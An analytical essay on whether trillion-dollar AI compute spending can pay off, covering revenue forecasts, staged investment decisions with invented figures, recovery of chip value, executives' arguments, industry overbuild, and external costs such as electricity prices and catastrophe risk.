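The argument for spending far more rests on the value of the work AI might replace. Employers and customers worldwide pay people roughly $60 trillion a year for their work. One percent of that, $600 billion, would be enough annual revenue to support the trillion-dollar cluster in the first example. If AI did a tenth of all paid work and developers charged a third of the wages it replaced, their revenue would be $2 trillion a year, which by the same formula would justify $3.3 trillion of capex. Employers would save the other $4 trillion in wages.

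Epoch AI has built a model of the world economy based on this reasoning. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes the model's three linked parts. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of tasks, and lets developers run more "digital workers" on the tasks it can already do. The additional output then pays for consumption and further investment. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximize a typical household's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

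Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner in their model would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. They put labor income at $50 trillion a year, so achieving full automation even a year sooner would be enormously valuable. If the model is close to right, they argue, today's investment is too cautious to be a bubble.

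The result depends on several assumptions:

- With enough compute, AI can eventually do every task. Training data doesn't limit it.
- Software can replace people in physical jobs without the cost of robots.
- The planner knows in advance how investment will turn out, unless the user switches on an option for uncertainty.
- Companies adopt the technology without the delays seen in practice.

Relaxing some of the model's assumptions changes the result less than one might expect. If there is a 50 percent chance that AI never automates more than 30 percent of tasks, and developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, initial investment falls from 24 to 15 percent of world output. The model's estimates are also too conservative in some respects, because it ignores progress in every technology except AI.

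Even so, the planner's $25 trillion is about 60 times what the four largest hyperscalers spent on capex in 2025, and Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. The default settings also produce world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a skeptical podcast review by empiricrafting, singled out that figure. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, advises against treating its results as precise predictions.

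Better settings wouldn't solve a more basic problem for investors, which is that GATE's planner counts every benefit to households, including lower prices, while a company that builds a cluster can count only what customers pay it. GATE is therefore weak evidence that the spenders would get their money back, though it is evidence that large spending could be good for the world.

### Who keeps the gain

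Competition can pass most of the benefit to customers. Sequoia compared data centers with railroads. The owner of the only track between two cities can charge a high price, but many companies rent out nearly identical chips by the hour. When equipment is expensive but each additional customer costs little to serve, as with airlines, competition tends to push prices down toward that small cost. The owners then can't recover what they paid for the equipment.

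The same pressure applies to models. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks halves every six to twelve months. Some competitors are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. PitchBook expects customers to stay anyway, because changing supplier is costly and an open model doesn't come with the same support or connections to a company's other software.

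A short lead matters a great deal to a lab that pays for one very large run. The run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP priced earlier would cost $124 billion to rent in four years. Treating the model as an asset that lasts one year, with a 10 percent return and a 50 percent margin, the lab needs

$124 billion × (1 + 0.10) ÷ 0.50 = $273 billion

of revenue from that model during the year. If rivals catch up after six months, it has to earn at a yearly rate of $521 billion while the lead lasts. The lab can reduce this burden if what it learned also improves the next model, or if customers stay after the lead has gone.

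Prices have already begun to fall while usage rises. 赵 reports in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好* that prices for Anthropic's tokens had fallen to a record low in October. Data from Ramp, a business payments company, showed AI use still rising quickly while spending was flat or falling, as open models gained share. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest users among Ramp's more than 85,000 US businesses peaked in July.

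Price cuts explain only a small part of Anthropic's slowdown. New prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Without those changes, revenue would have grown about 52 percent instead of 47, still far below the second quarter's 144 percent.

Adoption is also slow, because a company has to change how it works before a better model saves it much money. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1 percent in a year, which is an ordinary rate. That counts against plans that need most of the economy to pay for AI within the five-year life of a chip. AI may still be useful, since benefits concentrated in a few industries would hardly move the national figure.

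Sequoia called AI investment a bubble in 2024, but it also expected AI to create a huge amount of value and investors to bear most of the losses. This is compatible with GATE's result, since the dispute is about who gets the value and when. Revenue since then has weakened the case for a bubble. dcahn now sees a clearer way to pay for data centers, thanks to coding products, and is in awe of Anthropic's growth. According to 金融界, investors now largely accept that the hyperscalers' capex from 2023 to 2025 is earning a good return.

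But part of that return comes from the labs' own investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) cites reported accounts in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, so Microsoft received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers. A hyperscaler can report excellent returns as long as the labs' shareholders cover such losses. Spending by final customers is the better test of whether the investment can last. It has grown very fast but is still well below what capex in 2026 and 2027 requires.

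### Whether better scores have brought in revenue

Benchmark scores and revenue have both risen since 2023, but this is weak evidence that one drives the other, because almost everything else about AI has risen too. Changes in the pace of growth are more informative. The two labs' combined revenue run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate equivalent to 7.5-fold a year in the first eight months of 2026.

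You and Bye suggest that coding agents passed a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate had risen from $1 billion to $9 billion during that year, and it more than tripled in the following three months. OpenAI had grown similarly with ChatGPT, from $28 million in revenue in 2022, when its models were a niche product, to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023.

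Steady progress can produce such a jump. Suppose a coding agent attempts a job that would take a programmer 60 minutes, and the programmer needs 30 minutes to check the result. If the agent succeeds half the time, the programmer saves an average of 30 minutes of work but spends 30 checking, for no net gain. The net saving is 6 minutes per job at a 60 percent success rate and 18 minutes at 80 percent. A rise from 40 to 50 percent looks the same on a benchmark chart as a rise from 50 to 60, but only the second creates a product that people will pay for.

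The reverse happened in the autumn of 2026, when scores improved but revenue did not. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra was among the highest-rated models in November, but OpenAI's revenue run rate stayed at about $50 billion throughout. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links the stall to the newer model's reception. A forecaster who converted those scores directly into sales would have been wrong over those two months, though large customers may take longer than that to change their contracts.

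The coding jump is good evidence that thresholds exist, but it doesn't show where the next one is or whether the next jump will be as large. Software was an unusually favorable market, because programs can test much of the work and programmers already pay for tools. An agent for marketing or management would have to reach a higher success rate before checking its work took less time than doing it. We also can't tell how much of the jump came from the model's ability, the software around it, or customers hearing about the product, since all of these changed within a few months.

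This uncertainty greatly affects any revenue forecast. From $105 billion in August 2026, the two labs' combined run rate would reach about $790 billion after another year at the pace of early 2026, $315 billion if it tripled as in 2024, or about $170 billion at the 4 percent a month implied by Anthropic's August and September. You and Bye think that if the run rate passes $300 billion by August 2027 and benchmarks keep improving until then, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving at that point, because customers would still be adopting what already exists.

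## Deciding how much to commit, and when to stop

A developer has to order chips before it knows how fast revenue will grow or how much compute it will need to reach a given score. It can treat the extrapolated curve as evidence about its chance of success, then compare spending plans that allow for being wrong.

### One large bet or two stages

This example uses invented figures. A developer is considering a $300 billion program with a 30 percent chance of producing a model that pays back $800 billion. If the model disappoints, the developer can recover half the cost by selling the computers or putting them to other use. The expected gain is

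0.3 × $800 billion + 0.7 × $150 billion − $300 billion = $45 billion

The bet has a positive expected return, but the developer has a 70 percent chance of losing $150 billion. If the true chance of success is 23 percent instead of 30, the expected gain disappears.

Now suppose the developer first spends $30 billion of the $300 billion on a smaller model. That model's score has an 80 percent chance of correctly predicting whether the full program would succeed. The developer continues only if the score predicts success, and recovers half of the $30 billion if it stops.

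| Test result | What the full program would do | Chance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, so the developer continues | Succeed | 24% | $500 billion |
| Good, so the developer continues | Fail | 14% | −$150 billion |
| Bad, so the developer stops | Succeed | 6% | −$15 billion |
| Bad, so the developer stops | Fail | 56% | −$15 billion |

The expected gain across these outcomes is about $90 billion, twice that of the single bet. The test misses one in five successes but avoids four in five failures.

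So far the test costs no time. If the delay takes away a fraction d of the payoff, the staged gain becomes

$89.7 billion − d × $192 billion

This falls to $45 billion when d is about 0.23, so staging is better unless delay reduces the payoff by more than about 23 percent. At 10 percent interest, waiting a year reduces the payoff by 9 percent. A one-year test is then worthwhile if the chance that a rival takes the whole payoff in that year is below about 16 percent.

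That chance could easily be higher. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the leading developer's typical frontier release comes one week after a rival's. But when labs release this close together, they also share the market, so a delayed lab may lose only part of its payoff.

A test that is right less than 62 percent of the time does worse than committing at once, even if it causes no delay. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and average 6 points, as Owen's do, a test can be right 80 percent of the time when successful and failed programs end up about 13 points apart. With his 18-point error for single tasks, the gap would have to be 38 points.

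### Learning by waiting and learning by spending

Economists usually expect uncertainty to delay investment, because a company that waits can avoid a mistake it couldn't undo. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, point out that this reasoning assumes the company will learn more even if it does nothing. But a drug company learns whether a drug works only by running the trial. In that case, more uncertainty can be a reason to start sooner, provided the company can abandon the project if the results are bad.

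In the simplest version of their model, with no interest and with costs that become known only through spending, a company should start any project whose expected cost is below

C* = (1 + σ²/2) × V

where V is the payoff and σ measures the uncertainty about costs. With σ at 0.4, the company should start even if the expected cost is 8 percent above the payoff. The chance to stop if costs turn out high makes up the difference. When the uncertainty comes from outside, such as the price of materials, Crouzet and Eberly find the opposite, and more of it makes the company pause.

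Chip prices and customer demand will become clearer whether or not a developer spends anything. But the developer won't find out whether its own methods still work with ten times the compute unless it does a test run, or a rival tries something similar and publishes the result. The case for a test run is therefore stronger for a leader than for a lab that can learn from another lab's run.

Tewari (2026) reaches a similar view in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* about companies deciding whether to adopt AI. In his model, a small trial beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the trial costs. Faster progress can also justify postponing the full commitment, because a system installed early may benefit little from later improvements. A chip likewise gets no faster when the next generation comes out. Tewari, an investor, leaves competition out of the model, so a lab can't use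 it to decide how much a rival's head start should change its plan.

### What a failed program can recover

The example assumes the developer recovers half its money after a failure. Changing that share affects the single bet much more than the staged one.

| Share recovered after failure | Gain from committing at once | Gain from staging | Loss of payoff from delay at which staging stops being best |
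|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$60 billion | $59 billion | 31% |
| 25% | −$8 billion | $75 billion | 39% |
| 50% | $45 billion | $90 billion | 23% |
| 75% | $98 billion | $105 billion | 4% |

In the first two rows, the last column compares staging with not investing, because the single bet loses money. In the last row, staging is barely worthwhile. A company that can easily find another use for its computers has good reason to build quickly.

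At the moment, it is easy to find other uses for the chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that xAI had agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. At $2.40 an hour per H100-equivalent, Colossus 1 alone would bring in $6.3 billion a year, close to the $7 billion its hardware had cost by March 2025, when it was smaller. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a new data center pays for itself in about a year at on-demand prices, though an owner couldn't rent out millions of chips at once at those prices.

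The shortage of computing power may end before a program fails. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that analysts were trimming their forecasts in November even as companies that rent out chips described customers lined up for years. How much a lab recovers also depends on why its program failed. Rivals will want its computers if only its own methods disappoint, but if scaling disappoints everyone, all the labs will try to rent out their computers at the same time. Suppose the two kinds of failure are equally likely, and a lab recovers 80 percent in the first and 20 percent in the second. The average recovery is still 50 percent and the single bet still gains $45 billion on average, but it now has a 35 percent chance of losing $240 billion.

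A lab can also move idle chips into research, but this brings in no revenue. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute and earns $150 billion by using half of it to serve customers. If demand is half what the lab expected, a $50 billion profit becomes a $25 billion loss. The lab then has more compute for research, but the extra adds little to performance because the scaling curve is logarithmic. Amodei noted that raising training's share of the total from 50 to 70 percent costs $20 billion and gives only 1.4 times as much training compute. On a curve that rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that adds about 1.5 points.

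### What to order before the result

Long lead times can turn a one-year test into a three-year delay if the developer orders nothing until the test is over. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) prices such delays at $2.40 for each hour that a chip waits for power. That is the rental price of an H100, which the owner could have rented out instead. For a site with 100,000 chips, it comes to $2.1 billion a year.

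At that price, it is worth paying more for electricity that arrives sooner. Grid electricity usually costs less per kilowatt-hour, but getting a connection takes two and a half to five years, depending on the state. Off-grid solar panels and batteries take about two years. When Newkirk and colleagues include the cost of idle chips, a version of this system is the cheapest option in 85 percent of US locations. That share would fall to about 55 percent if gas plants took three years instead of four. The result also depends on chip rents staying high for years. In a typical location, the grid becomes the better choice if a chip-hour is worth less than $1.61.

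Only a developer that already has the chips, or has promised to pay for them, loses that rent. One that has secured land and power but no chips loses much less by waiting. The whole $300 billion program would need about 8 gigawatts, and gas plants to supply that cost about $7 billion at 2024 prices, so the first $30 billion could pay for both the test and the power for the second stage. The developer would need to reserve turbines soon, because new ones have waiting lists of four to seven years, according to Newkirk and colleagues.

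### How executives justify the spending

Leaders of the largest companies have mostly argued that spending too little is riskier than spending too much. In 2024, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told analysts that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than that of over-investing, Fierce Network reported. Alphabet's quarterly capital spending had by then nearly doubled to $13.2 billion, and it has since nearly quadrupled from that level.

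In October 2026 Alphabet's chief investment officer, Ruth Porat, defended the company's plan to increase spending again in 2027. In *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, Shontell (2026) asked her about a prediction by Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies. Wood thinks the boom will most likely end in massive capital destruction as cheap Chinese models undercut American ones. Porat replied that demand was strong and Alphabet was short of capacity.

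Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's spending more simply that month, saying "Our investments are paying off." Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, also reports that Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to −$2.1 billion in a year. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and had released its first frontier model only a week earlier, so its revenue growth is weak evidence of the return on frontier training.

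Pichai's argument is more convincing for Alphabet than for a lab that rents its computers. Alphabet can use spare capacity for search and its cloud customers, which puts it near the bottom row of the recovery table. Even so, its long-term debt more than quadrupled in a year, to about $98 billion at the end of June.

In the February interview, Amodei described the opposite danger, committing to too much compute. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion. Two more years at that pace would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The company could order $1 trillion of compute a year to start then, a $5 trillion commitment over five years. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt." He said the same would happen if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year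 instead of tenfold.

Events since then support his caution. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its late-summer pace, it would reach about $130 billion a year by the end of 2027, when the bill for the larger order would have been $1 trillion.

His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how this fitted with Amodei's belief that AI would soon match a country of geniuses, since that would surely be worth trillions. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it, which might take one to five years. When Patel said that a lab would gain from buying more if its competitor was buying a trillion dollars' worth, Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also said that some rivals "have not written down the spreadsheet," though he was not a neutral judge of them.

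### When everyone fears losing

Each company's case for spending can be sound on its own assumptions while the industry builds too much. Suppose five labs each think they have a 30 percent chance of winning an $800 billion prize that only one can win. These estimates add up to 150 percent, so they can't all be right. If the labs are equally matched, each has at most a 20 percent chance, and each program loses an average of $20 billion.

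A lab might go ahead even if it knew this. If dropping out would cost it existing business worth $50 billion, and staying in would protect that business, a $20 billion loss is the better choice. If all five labs reason this way and spend, together they lose $100 billion that they would have kept if all of them had held back. They would probably lose more, because at least four of them would have computers to get rid of at the same time.

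Business Chief's *CEO Sundar Pichai Says No Firm is Safe in AI Market Shakeout* quotes Pichai as saying that in investment cycles "we overshoot collectively as an industry," as companies did with the internet, which still changed the world. Even if AI benefits society in the same way, the investors who financed the excess could lose money.

Competition may still produce less investment than society would want. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* models two developers who decide each month whether to release a new model. They release more often than a cartel would, because each release takes customers from the other. But developers capture only part of the value a release creates, and this discourages releases more than the chance to take customers encourages them. A release in the paper costs at most about $1 billion, so the finding may not carry over to a $300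 billion program.

Lenders can also limit an overbuild. Market strategist Ed Yardeni, quoted in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026), considers tighter financing healthy because it directs capital to better projects. Tighter financing has already raised borrowing costs for smaller companies that rent out chips. But it restrains the companies with the weakest finances, which aren't necessarily the ones with the worst projects.

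### Costs to others

None of these calculations includes harm to people outside the deal. The most serious such harm would be a catastrophe caused by a more capable system. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses scientists in every field. In the model, each lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the risk that its speed adds for all three.

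In the main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A rule limiting all three labs would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit would be lost. This weakens the case for one company giving up its lead and strengthens the case for a rule that binds everyone.

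The 18 months and the 75 percent come from another group's scenario, and Gan presents them as illustrations, not estimates. He also tries 25 percent, but below about 12 percent the model can't reproduce the racing speed it assumes, so it is of little use to a reader who thinks the danger is small. In one respect the model may understate the case for slowing down, because the common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff and leaves out everyone else's losses.

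Even a small chance of large harm to others could outweigh the developer's gain. If the $300 billion program added a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a year's world output, worth about $100 trillion, the expected cost to others would be $100 billion, more than the $90 billion the developer gains by staging the program.

Nobody can measure the probability behind this cost, and a made-up number can justify any conclusion. Leaving the cost out doesn't avoid the problem, because that amounts to using zero, which is also made up. A fairer objection is that a calculation that counts harm to others should also count benefits to them, such as new medicines and lower prices, which could be very large. A lab may also argue that stopping would prevent little harm because a rival would build the same system anyway. Gan's result partly supports this, but every lab can make the same argument, and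 some of the risk comes from the race itself.

I think a developer should include the cost, at least as a range. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so any larger loss falls on people who never agreed to the risk. The developer also has an incentive to choose a low number. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admits his company struggles to balance safety with profits.

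Electricity costs are easier to measure. Newkirk and colleagues cite a report by Virginia's legislature, which found that data center growth could add $37 a month to a typical household's costs. They also cite a national projection that prices will rise by up to 57 percent in some regions by 2030. Large training runs can also disturb the local power supply, because thousands of chips change their power use together within milliseconds.

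Part of a rise in electricity prices is a transfer from customers to power companies, so not all of it is a loss to society. *AI for AI* (2026) models the power market and shows that new power plants lower prices, but that a company that already owns plants gains less from each new one because lower prices reduce its income from the others. Households may therefore wait a long time for lower prices. A developer can avoid much of this argument by budgeting and paying for its own grid upgrades and power plants.

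### Signs to continue, slow down or stop

The best time to stop a program is early. In the example, after the developer has spent S billion dollars, stopping is better than finishing if the chance of success is below

(150 − S/2) ÷ 650

| Already spent | Stop if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% |
| $30 billion | 21% |
| $150 billion | 12% |
| $240 billion | 5% |

The threshold falls because the developer needs less money to finish and can recover only half of what it has spent. Near the end, continuing with a 6 percent chance of success can be rational, even though starting the project at those odds would have been a terrible decision. A developer that reviews the project after spending most of the money will almost always conclude that it should finish.

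The developer should write down what it will measure, and which results would change the plan, before it spends the first $30 billion. For the invented program, the list might look like this:

| Sign | Continue | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the smaller model | Less than 6 points below forecast | 6–12 points below | More than 12 points below |
| Share of real work that customers accept unchanged | At or above target | Below target but rising | Below target and no longer rising |
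| Customer revenue per dollar of compute | Over $1.50 | $1.00–1.50 | Under $1.00 for two quarters |
| Rent for one H100-hour | Over $2.00 | $1.50–2.00 | Under $1.50 |
| Outside safety tests | Within agreed limits | Unclear | Over a limit |

The score limits are one and two times Owen's average error. The $1.50 revenue figure comes from Amodei's example of a healthy lab, and Anthropic earned $1.72 in the third quarter. In Goldman Sachs's study, owners need an H100 rent of roughly $1.50 for a 15 percent return. Lower rents reduce what the developer could recover but also make renting cheaper, so "stop" in that row means the developer should stop buying chips and consider renting them.

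Slowing down means keeping the land and power, postponing chip orders and running another test. The safety limits should override the other rows, which measure only the developer's own gain. If a rival reaches the target first, the developer should estimate the payoff again, because the original $800 billion may have assumed a lead that no longer exists.

Someone whose pay or position doesn't depend on the program should judge the results. The contracts also have to let the lab act on those results, because a lab that must pay for its computers whether or not it uses them saves little by stopping. So each review should happen before the next order becomes binding.
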